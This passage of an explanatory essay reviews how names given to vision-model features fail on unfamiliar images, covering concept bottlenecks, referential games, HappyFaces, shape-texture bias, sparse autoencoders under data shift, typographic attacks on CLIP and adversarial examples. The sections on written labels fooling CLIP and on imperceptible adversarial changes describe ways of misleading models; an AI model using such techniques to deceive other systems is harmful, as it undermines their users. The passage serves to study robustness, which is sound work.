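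Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In the three-bird example, rounding reduces accuracy from 100% to 67%. Espinosa Zarlenga reports a similar loss in a real test with bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. Another model, which had 500 extra numbers without names or labels alongside its 22 concept scores, identified 73.3%. The two models recognised the concepts almost equally well.

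Extra numbers of this kind had often kept people's corrections from changing a model's predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga solved this by adding a training error that measures how well the model predicts the species after the correct concept values replace its own. The model then responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species were also among the top five in the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 without the added error.

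Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and that it's unclear in what sense a model with such leakage is less interpretable. The first conclusion is convincing, at least for corrections, but the second seems too generous, since the extra numbers account for almost 26 percentage points of accuracy and nobody knows what they represent. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the named concepts only partly explain the answers, but replies that this is also true of models without leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete. Still, an unnamed number that separates ravens from blackbirds is better than a "dark wings" score with the same information hidden in it, because nobody will mistake the unnamed number for wing colour.

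### Two networks and a picture of nothing

The two parts of a bottleneck model are in a similar position to two players who win or lose together and can agree on a code. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied what happens when nobody gives the players any names to start with. They used a *referential game*, which works as follows:

1. One network, the Sender, receives two images of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and information about which is the target.
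2. It sends one of 100 symbols, which have no meaning at first.
3. A second network, the Receiver, gets the symbol and the two images in random order, and picks one.
4. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward, and training adjusts them to earn more.

In a harder version, the Receiver gets different images of the same two kinds of thing, such as another beaver and another bayonet. This should encourage the networks to develop a symbol for beavers, because they can no longer rely on the details of one photograph. The images came from 463 ImageNet categories, and an older classifier had converted each image into 4,096 numbers.

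Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced these numbers with random noise. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time:

| Training | Test: same images | Test: different images | Test: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The networks communicated successfully even when the images were just noise. They could do this with a relative code, in which one symbol means that the target has the higher value of some quantity and another means that it has the lower. Such a code works for images of objects as well as for noise. If the networks used one, the symbol should change when the other image becomes the target, and it did for more than 99% of the noise pairs. The researchers saw the same patterns with as few as two symbols, which is too few to name 463 kinds of thing.

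Two people could also agree on a way to tell noise patterns apart, so success on noise doesn't by itself prove that the networks had no concepts. The networks' similarities between images are better evidence. After successful training on the same images, the Sender's and Receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those of the original classifier. The grouping they agreed on makes no sense to people. In the Sender, the cosine similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

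In the harder game, the networks succeeded 83% of the time with different photographs, which requires some property that one beaver shares with another. Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the networks didn't capture the concepts in the images is therefore too strong for this game. But the shared property could be as crude as "browner than the other picture", which is far from the concept "beaver".

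Later researchers changed the game to make crude codes less useful. In the version used in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), the Sender gets only the target and the Receiver has to find it among 128 images, so the Sender can't use a code that compares two pictures. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) also describes adding noise to the Sender's image or rotating it. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that in most such experiments the players get their input from a fixed, pretrained network. The results are therefore limited to how the players use that network's features, and don't show how they would learn visual features of their own.

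CLIP's training is also a kind of referential game, in which an image network and a text network have to match each image with its caption among thousands. Here, though, people wrote the messages. The networks can't invent the word "beaver", but they can link it to anything in the photographs that usually identifies the right caption, such as a river. Successful signalling shows that a message carries enough information for the choices that came up, which is much less than the name transfer game requires. A better test would put a person in the Receiver's place. If people could learn a symbol from a few examples and then use it to pick the right picture from new pairs, including one with a beaver on a lawn in one picture and an otter in a river in the other, that would be evidence of a shared concept.

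## How a concept's meaning comes apart on unfamiliar images

Photographs nearly always show beavers near water, so a feature that responds to riverbanks is active on almost the same pictures as one that responds to beavers, and the label "beaver" seems to fit both. Telling the two features apart requires different images, such as a beaver on a lawn.

Karmacharya and colleagues use *covariate shift* to mean a change in p(x), how often an image x occurs, as when a model trained on clear photographs is given blurred ones. They use *semantic shift* to mean a change in p(y | x), the probability that y is the correct label for x. The charcoal from Togo is an example of semantic shift, since the same photograph shows a stove by one dataset's definition but not by another's. Researchers also use "semantic shift" for pictures of things outside a model's categories, such as handwritten digits given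 to an ImageNet classifier.

The beaver on the lawn is an example of a kind of covariate shift that changes which patterns occur together. Two patterns a and b, such as a beaver and a river, may each look the same and be as common as before, while the frequency of their combination, p(a, b), changes. Such a shift is easy to overlook because the beaver and the lawn each look ordinary, whereas blur in a photograph is visible.

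### Four rules for a happy face

Aligned AI, a company that Stuart Armstrong co-founded, built a test for this problem and introduced it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Every image in the test, which is called HappyFaces, shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled training images, all the smiling faces say "HAPPY" and all the others say "SAD". A network trained on them could be learning to recognise emotions or to read. Two further rules fit the labels just as well:

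| Face and word | Smiling | Says "HAPPY" | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" (in training) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Not smiling, "SAD" (in training) | no | no | no | no |
| Smiling, "SAD" (new) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" (new) | no | yes | no | yes |

Whenever two patterns coincide in the training images, a feature may follow either one. Training adjusts the weights only in response to errors on those images, and both patterns produce the same errors, so training doesn't favor one over the other. Checking a feature named "smiling" on more images from the same source won't show which pattern it follows, because it will match its name either way.

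### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the classic version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two claims imply different things about emeralds first examined later. This makes grue a more practical problem than Quine's rabbit, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" apply to exactly the same pictures.

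"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the words we start with. "Bleen" is "grue" with the colours swapped. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", and would think our word was the artificial one. Goodman proposed trusting the words that people have already used successfully in many predictions.

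A common reply is that real learners favor some of the rules that fit their data over others, much as the reply to Quine appeals to what people find similar. A network's design and training algorithm make some rules much easier to learn than others. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that these preferences must be strong. About half of the functions that match the training labels get any given yes-or-no test image wrong, and each further image halves the number that are still right on every one, yet trained networks regularly end up among the few that get nearly all the test images right.

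This explains why learning works at all, but a network may not share people's preferences. The HappyFaces post predicts that a typical network will follow the word, because large letters are more prominent than a facial expression. People who had to sort the same pictures by mood would look at the faces. The commenter suggests comparing two learners by training one on the other's answers and checking whether they generalise the same way. If a person supplied those answers, this would directly test whether a network shares human preferences.

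### From 2% to 50%

Correlations in real collections are seldom perfect. Suppose that smiling and the caption "happy" coincide in 98% of the training images, and that a second collection contains all four combinations equally often:

| Face | Caption | Training images | Balanced images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | "happy" | 49% | 25% | 0.51 |
| Not smiling | "sad" | 49% | 25% | 0.51 |
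| Smiling | "sad" | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| Not smiling | "happy" | 1% | 25% | 25 |

The rules "smiling" and "has the caption 'happy'" disagree on the last two rows, which make up 2% of the training images and 50% of the balanced ones. So a name for a feature could be right 98% of the time during testing and only 50% of the time afterwards, even though the feature hasn't changed.

There is a general limit on how bad this can get. Let D be the set of images on which two rules disagree, p the training distribution and q the new one. Then

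q(D) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ p(D) · max [q(x)/p(x)]

where the sum and the maximum run over the images in D. The fraction q(x)/p(x) is the *density ratio*, which measures how much more common an image has become. The disagreement on new images is therefore at most the disagreement in training times the largest density ratio. In the example, this is 2% × 25 = 50%, so the limit is reached exactly.

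Even after a test finds no disagreement, the bound may guarantee little. Someone who compares a feature with its name on 300 random training images and finds no disagreement can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 1%. If some combinations become 25 times as common in new images, the bound still allows disagreement on 25% of those images. With only 25 random training images, the test would miss a true disagreement rate of 2% 60% of the time. If a combination never occurred in training, as in HappyFaces, its density ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

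The 2% of exceptions do push training somewhat towards the right rule. If the labels follow the faces, a network that relies on the captions gets every exception wrong. But it could memorise the exceptions and still rely on the captions for everything else, which would leave the feature's main rule unchanged.

### Asking which rule was meant

When the training data fits more than one rule, a model could learn several and request human input. Aligned AI calls this approach *concept extrapolation*. Given an image of a smiling face with the word "SAD" written on it, the model should detect that its training data fits both an emotion classifier and a text classifier, then request a label from a person. The label provides information about both that image and the task as a whole.

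HappyFaces tests the first half of this. An algorithm gets the labelled images and an unlabelled set that includes some "cross types" (smiling with "SAD", or not smiling with "HAPPY"). It must produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. The *mix rate* is the share of cross types in the unlabelled set, and the challenge is to succeed when it is low. The test uses equal numbers of all four combinations. Two classifiers that both followed the word would get 100% of the words and 50% of the expressions right, so an algorithm can average 75% without telling expressions apart.

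DivDis, an earlier method, looks for classifiers that fit the labels but are statistically independent on the unlabelled images. It tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%, which makes sense because if both patterns are equally common, their correlation at mix rate m is 1 − 2m. The correlation is zero when m is 50% but 0.8 when m is 10%, so at 10% DivDis is looking for independent patterns when the actual patterns are strongly correlated. Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

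In the post's discussion, one commenter proposed sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters and using them to build both classifiers. Another asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures so that one classifier gets only the word and the other only the face. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the two patterns are. Such knowledge would be very welcome outside the benchmark, but there may be nobody who has it, for example when a medical scan contains a signal that no radiologist has ever seen and so could not crop out.

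A single question may also not be enough to tell which rule a person is using. If they say that a smiling face with the word "SAD" counts as happy, they may require a smile, or they may accept either a smile or the word "HAPPY". A second question, about an unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY", would distinguish these rules.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether people and models classify images by shape or by texture. In ordinary photographs, things shaped like cats have cat fur, so the rules "cat-shaped" and "cat-furred" pick out nearly the same images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched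 the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50's did so 22.1% of the time.

The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. So the network could learn to use shape, but small patches of texture were often enough to classify the normal photographs. A related network that processed only 9 by 9 pixels at a time had the right category among its top five answers for 70% of normal ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones when it was trained on those.

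*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original result. The researchers point out that the "textures" also contained colours and bits of shape, and that these textures covered the background as well as the object, which added evidence for the texture's category. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

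Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, smoothed away the texture, or removed the colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy 20 people and several networks kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
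|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well on images without texture but badly on images without local shape. Better training removed much of this weakness, and CLIP's results were close to people's on every measure. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and many trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

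These results contradict the earlier ones less than the two titles suggest. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for the right texture and 2 for the right shape, then picks the category with the most points. It will call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, by 3 points to 2. If someone smooths away the fur of an ordinary cat, the network will still call it a cat, by 2 points to 0. A network can therefore favor texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify an image by shape alone. Burgert and colleagues also used mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, which probably contained more evidence than was needed to classify them.

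The conflict test is more relevant for predicting what a feature will do when patterns that usually appear together are separated, but it needs good images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often couldn't agree on what the textures in the old images showed. Agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for a new set of textures. They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture answers, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

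On their own test, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost no preference. All the versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP they tested preferred shape. But their test measures how well a model recognises each kind of pattern on its own, so it doesn't fully replace a test of which kind the model favours when they conflict.

The balance between shape and texture can shift without any change to the model. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, classified by shape 99% of the time, which seemed to be a benefit of learning to generate images. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They tested an OpenCLIP model that normally classified by shape 60% of the time, and this share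 rose as they blurred the pictures more. Its mistakes also became more like people's than Imagen's were. People had seen each picture for only a fifth of a second, when human vision relies mostly on coarse detail, so the human results also depend on the viewing conditions.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with the same design and training images, varying only the balance between two training goals: naming the category and modelling which images are likely. On all six comparisons with people, including reliance on shape versus texture, the most human-like networks were trained on a mixture of the two goals. This is further evidence that when two patterns coincide in the training images, the images alone don't determine which one a network will use.

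### An apple labelled "iPod"

In the previous examples, a model's concept follows the wrong one of two patterns, but a concept can also include both. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to a subject in many forms. For example, a "Spider-Man" unit responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero and to the written word "spider".

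People also connect Spider-Man with his name, but CLIP often confuses a thing with a word for it, which people don't do. The Decoder describes CLIP's most famous mistake, in which it labeled an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod. Goh and colleagues measured how often writing words over ImageNet photographs caused such errors. Adding "trash" made the model label the photograph a waste container in 95.4% of cases, although the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. Adding "meow" made it label the photograph a Siamese cat in 46.5% of cases.

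A model that learns to match pictures with captions can reasonably group iPods with the written word "iPod". A picture containing the word probably has a caption about iPods, whether or not it shows one. The rules "shows an iPod" and "belongs with a caption about iPods" rarely give different answers in such data, and CLIP's training rewards only the second. People call the unit or direction "iPod" with the first rule in mind.

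A unit's meaning can also change with how strongly it responds. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a unit that responds to East Africa, without knowing how strongly each image activated it. The unit responded most strongly to flags, country names and other clear national symbols. Its medium responses, which are much more common, were mostly to people's ethnicity. A name based on the top images would fit those images but be quite misleading about what the unit usually responds to.

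In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested how common these errors still were. They photographed 660 kinds of object beside sticky notes with unrelated words, then covered the words to make a clean version of each picture. Models had to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the notes reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99% to 40%, but GPT-4o fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%.

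Accuracy on the pictures with notes depends heavily on the training images. One network design scored 91.8% after training on one collection and 68.4% after training on another. Accuracy also depends on the language model attached to the image network. An OpenAI CLIP model got 34% right by itself, but LLaVA, a large chatbot that used the CLIP model to process images, got 85% right. CLIP's image network must therefore pass on much of the information needed to tell an object from its label, even though CLIP doesn't use that information when it compares pictures with words.

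Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, provide causal evidence that CLIP does much of its reading in parts that researchers can switch off with little harm to its recognition of objects. They identified the parts of CLIP's attention steps that carry information about text and suppressed them. Recognition of objects in images with misleading words improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on other images fell by at most 1%. In the final embedding, the concept "iPod" covers both the device and the written word, but some of its components are narrower.

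Current models that answer questions about images vary a great deal in which pattern they follow. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, gave models and people the same pictures with seven kinds of conflict and asked which option best described each image. These are the results for three of them:

| | Object rather than written word | Left picture rather than right | Coarse detail rather than fine |
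|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67.5% | 51.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.4% | 72.2% | 44.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.7% | 47.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% | 53.3% | 55.8% |

People chose the written word almost a third of the time, so Gemma's stronger preference for the object doesn't make it more humanlike, though it may be more useful for some tasks. When Gavrikov and colleagues told the models whether to use the object or the word, all three did so at least 96% of the time. These models have both concepts, and the wording of the question determines which one they apply.

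Instructions worked much less well for coarse and fine detail. Qwen chose the coarse pattern 63.1% of the time when told to, and the fine one 58.2%. Linear probes suggest this is because the numbers that the image network passes to the language model carry only weak information about several of the cues that were hard to control with instructions. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) had found similar limits for shape and texture. Its prompts shifted the balance between the two, but didn't fundamentally change which one the models relied on.

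### Patterns that people can't see

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. One example is the altered photograph of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon. Such images are the extreme case of the density-ratio problem. They practically never occur among normal photographs, so even near-perfect agreement on normal photographs is almost no evidence of agreement on adversarial examples.

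Changes too small to see can have a large effect on a unit's output. For example, a unit might compute a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in an image, where each value is between 0 and 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every value with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowering the others by the same amount would be invisible, but it would increase the sum by 150,528 × 0.01/255 = 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by only about 0.015.

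This explains how the changes add up, but not why a network would have weights that respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the invisible patterns really do predict the category in normal photographs. They tested this with small photographs from ten categories:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and altered it slightly so that a trained network labelled it "cat". To people, it still looked like a dog.
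2. They gave it the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
3. They trained a new network on these images, nearly all of which had labels that looked wrong.
4. They tested the new network on normal photographs with correct labels.

When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, they gave every image in a category the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people can see would have learned the wrong answers. The new network still got about 44% right. It could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so they must contain something that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

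On this account, a network has at least two rules for "cat", one based on what people can see and one based on patterns they can't. Both work on photographs, and training rewards both. People can't find the second rule by looking at top images, just as they couldn't find the racial signal in X-rays that way. But in a published reply, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some adversarial examples that don't fit this account. They fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal photographs. Some errors therefore come from flaws in a particular network rather than from real patterns that people can't see.

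If the trouble comes from patterns that people can't see, one remedy is to make those patterns less useful. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried this in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* by giving a network several versions of each image at different resolutions. Suppose an attacker makes neighbouring pixels alternately slightly lighter and darker. In a smaller copy that averages each block of four pixels, the changes cancel out. To affect all the copies, the attacker has to make larger-scale changes, which people are more likely to see.

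The remaining errors looked surprisingly meaningful. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes. People can see why these changes make the pictures more like a mountain or a dinosaur, but they can't see what makes the altered panda more like a gibbon.

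Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported that their networks resisted attacks unusually well, but later in 2024 Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found that the method's random noise and its way of combining answers had made it hard for standard attacks to find the most damaging changes. Attacks designed to get around this removed most of the reported resistance, with changes no larger than those in the original tests. The mountain and the dinosaur are still evidence that training on several resolutions makes some of a network's preferences more human. But they are only the errors that a weaker attack could find, and much subtler changes also cause errors.

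## How interpretation tools perform when the data change

Interpreters name a feature using one set of images, but the model is then used on others. Suppose researchers fit an SAE to an animal classifier using daylight photographs and label one SAE element "stripes". A nature reserve then runs the classifier on infrared pictures taken at night, and the label no longer helps anyone predict what the classifier will do.

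### Three failures that look alike

Any of these could have gone wrong:

- *New response*: the element is now also active for things without stripes, such as the shadows of branches.
- *New use*: the element still follows stripes, but later layers react to it differently, perhaps because its effect depends on colours that infrared pictures lack.
- *Poor fit*: the network may be working as before, but the SAE learned its dictionary from daylight activations and describes the night ones badly.

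To tell these apart, researchers can collect daylight and night pictures, ask people to mark the stripes without seeing any activations, and run three checks on both sets:

1. Replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, remove nothing, and count how often the network's answer changes.
2. Compare the element's activation with the marks people made, and check whether it falls when someone paints over the stripes.
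3. Set the element to zero in pictures with stripes and measure how much the score for "zebra" drops, compared with the drop from removing a random element.

| What went wrong at night | Reconstruction alone changes more answers | Element follows the stripes | Removing it lowers "zebra" as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| New response | no | no | yes |
| New use | no | yes | no |
| Poor fit | yes | unclear | unclear |

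If the reconstruction is bad, the other two checks mean little, and the researchers should fit a new dictionary to the night pictures before repeating those checks. If the new dictionary has an element that tracks stripes, the problem was in the old dictionary. Fitting a new dictionary is worth trying even when the reconstruction looks good, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately from unhelpful elements.

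In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied most of these methods to a classifier for 70 families of aircraft. Sharma blurred the spot where an element was active and, as a control, a random spot in the same photograph. Sharma also set elements to zero, with random elements as a control, and measured how much the reconstruction alone changed the classifier's output. All the photographs came from one collection, so the study didn't test a shift in the data, but repeating the measurements on a second collection would. That would be useful for elements such as one whose main theme is rear landing gear but whose top images all show Boeing 737s. Those images don't show whether it would respond to the landing gear of another aircraft.

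### One network, several probing sets

A name can also be wrong from the start because of the images used to choose it. The best-known warning about this comes from research on a language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT, a model from 2018. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and in those from novels, people took documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. Each theme was clear, and anyone who had used only one collection would have been confident in it.

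The annotators didn't know whether they were looking at random sentences or the ones that most activated a unit or direction. Both annotators found a theme in 80% of the sets for units and 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions. Szegedy had found a similar result with images. Across four collections of sentences, a unit had an average of 2.5 different themes.

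Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the embedding. Each collection occupies its own region, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar. A unit's top sentences lie at the far edge of the region in that unit's direction, so they usually share a theme. In another collection's region, the sentences at the edge share a different theme. Some directions are meaningful only within one collection's region. To measure how common this was, the researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of unit-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia collections, but only 5.9% of pairs had the same trend in both. That is about twice what we would expect if the two collections were unrelated, so some directions keep their meaning, but most of the trends didn't carry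 over.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in vision. They explained one scene classifier using two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had labelled objects and parts. Network Dissection gave 123 units a label with both datasets, and about half of those units got very different labels (60 by the main count, 69 in the appendix). One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another was labelled "washer" and "bicycle".

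Polysemantic units could explain this, but only seven of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their labels. That isn't strong evidence against polysemanticity, because a unit's overlap score depends on how common the concept is in the probing set. Network Dissection counts a unit as active at its top 0.5% of positions, whatever the probing set contains. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to horses, and horses cover 0.01% of the positions in a collection. The unit's overlap score for "horse" is then 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, below the threshold of 0.04. The other 98% of its active area must cover other things, and the unit may be labeled for one of those instead.

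TCAV was just as sensitive to the choice of images. Ramaswamy's team fitted linear probes for 32 concepts on each probing set. The probes detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two directions found for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078. The three-unit layer shows how this can happen. A probe fitted to the zebra and the grey horse could use unit 2 alone, with a cut-off of 1, because that unit is 2 for the zebra and 0 for the horse. A probe fitted to the two shirts could use unit 1 alone, with a cut-off of 1.5, because that unit is 2 for the striped shirt and 1 for the plain one. Both probes are perfect on their own photographs, and their cosine similarity is zero. However, the animal probe classifies the plain shirt as striped, and the shirt probe classifies the grey horse as striped. Fitting one probe to all four photographs would prevent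 both mistakes.

### Which images should an interpreter use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing sets that resemble the model's training images. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the classifier's last layer on the probing set to copy the original model's answers. The copy agreed with the original on 75.7% of images for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. An explanation based on a short list of labelled concepts probably can't match the original more often than a copy with access to all the network's features.

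This is good advice for describing what a feature usually does, but following it can hide what the feature would do on other data. Hernandez and colleagues used their description method, MILAN, to examine 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect privacy. Using unblurred photographs as the probing set, they found 142 units that responded to faces, compared with 213 in models trained on the ordinary images. Some seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. A probing set that matched the blurred training images would have hidden this.

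So an interpreter needs both kinds of images. Bolukbasi's team likewise recommends checking every interpretation on several datasets. A name that holds on all of them is more likely to hold on the next one, though this is never guaranteed.

Newer tools haven't removed the problem. Agents like MAIA and SAIA generate their own test images, so they don't depend on a fixed collection, but they can miss patterns that nobody thinks of generating. SAEs depend on images both for learning the dictionary and for naming its elements. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge whether the names it had given to the most active elements fitted 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 200 pictures of unfamiliar things and 200 altered or restyled pictures of familiar things. The names fitted the other two sets less often than the ordinary photographs, and the gap was larger in later layers.

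Some of this gap comes from the design of the SAE. It keeps a fixed number of elements active, 128 or 384 depending on the layer, even if an image contains hardly anything that the dictionary covers. A picture of a handwritten digit activates as many elements as a street scene does, so some of the names it gets will not fit. Much of what looks like a new response may therefore be the dictionary's poor fit to the image.

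### Sparse autoencoders on shifted data

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, asked whether SAE elements still carry useful information when images change. They fitted SAEs to the embeddings of three models on ImageNet photographs. They then trained linear classifiers on either the original embeddings or the SAE's activations, and tested both on four shifted collections. These are the accuracies (%) without and with the SAE:

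| Model | New photographs | Pencil sketches | Hard photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

I don't think the table in Olson and colleagues' paper supports their conclusion that SAEs improve generalisation to shifted images. Accuracy rose in five of the 12 comparisons and fell in seven, and the average over the four collections fell for every model. The results for DINOv2 are hard to predict from how unusual the pictures look, since the SAE helped slightly with sketches and did badly with paintings and cartoons. Accuracy also doesn't show whether an element's name is correct. A classifier can do well with an element called "fur" that responds to pencil shading in a sketch, as long as the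 shading helps to identify the animal.

The most detailed account of why a dictionary stops fitting comes from work on language models. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that a layer's activations are strongest along a limited number of directions, r, and that these directions can change with the data. Let Π_new be the projection onto the r strongest directions for the new data, and Π_dict the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary. The *faithfulness gap* is the distance between them:

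Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

They prove that the extra information lost by using the dictionary's directions instead of the best ones grows with the square of this gap, Δ, and lies between (γ/2)Δ² and (β/2)Δ². β is the difference in strength between the layer's strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the difference in strength between the last of the r directions included and the first one left out.

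For example, a layer might have two units, with r = 1. If the average squared activation on the new data is 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular one, the best single direction loses 1 out of 10. If the dictionary's direction is 30 degrees off, then Δ² = 0.5 and the extra loss is (9 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 2, so the dictionary loses 3 out of 10. Real dictionaries are more flexible, and those in the study had 32 times as many elements as the layer had units, so the loss in the theorem is only a proxy for a real SAE's loss.

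The correction first rotates the dictionary onto the new directions, changing it as little as possible, and then adjusts the elements to reconstruct the new activations better. The encoder stays the same, so every input activates the same elements as strongly as before. The method needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors and took 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, a mid-sized language model, compared with about four hours to train a new dictionary.

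The researchers measured how much the model's output score falls when they remove the 32 most important elements, where a larger fall means that the elements capture more of what the model uses. They also measured how much replacing the activations with the reconstruction changes the model's prediction error, where less is better. These are some of the results for SAEs, before and after the correction:

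| Model and text | Effect of removing elements | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.667 → 0.809 | 0.0089 → 0.0037 |
| GPT-2, prompts that invite false answers | 1.134 → 1.303 | 0.0406 → 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 1.690 → 1.946 | 0.0170 → 0.0098 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that invite false answers | 0.789 → 0.794 | 0.0652 → 0.0602 |

The correction matched or beat training a new dictionary in most comparisons, though it helped much less with Llama, the largest model. One result counts against the geometric explanation. In a test on GPT-2 with a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE, the rotation alone closed the gap completely, but the effect of removing elements fell from 0.74 to 0.44. It rose to 0.96 only after the second step. A large gap may well indicate a problem, but closing it is not enough to make the elements faithful.

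The correction leaves the encoder unchanged, which only partly helps people who rely on the elements' names. If an element called "stripes" responds to the shadows of branches, it will still do so after the correction, because the method changes only what the element contributes to the reconstruction. This addresses poor fit but doesn't remove the new response. Lim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the activations doesn't guarantee that the meanings stay the same. It should be possible to apply the method to vision models, but the study's main experiments don't include any.

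### Detecting unfamiliar images

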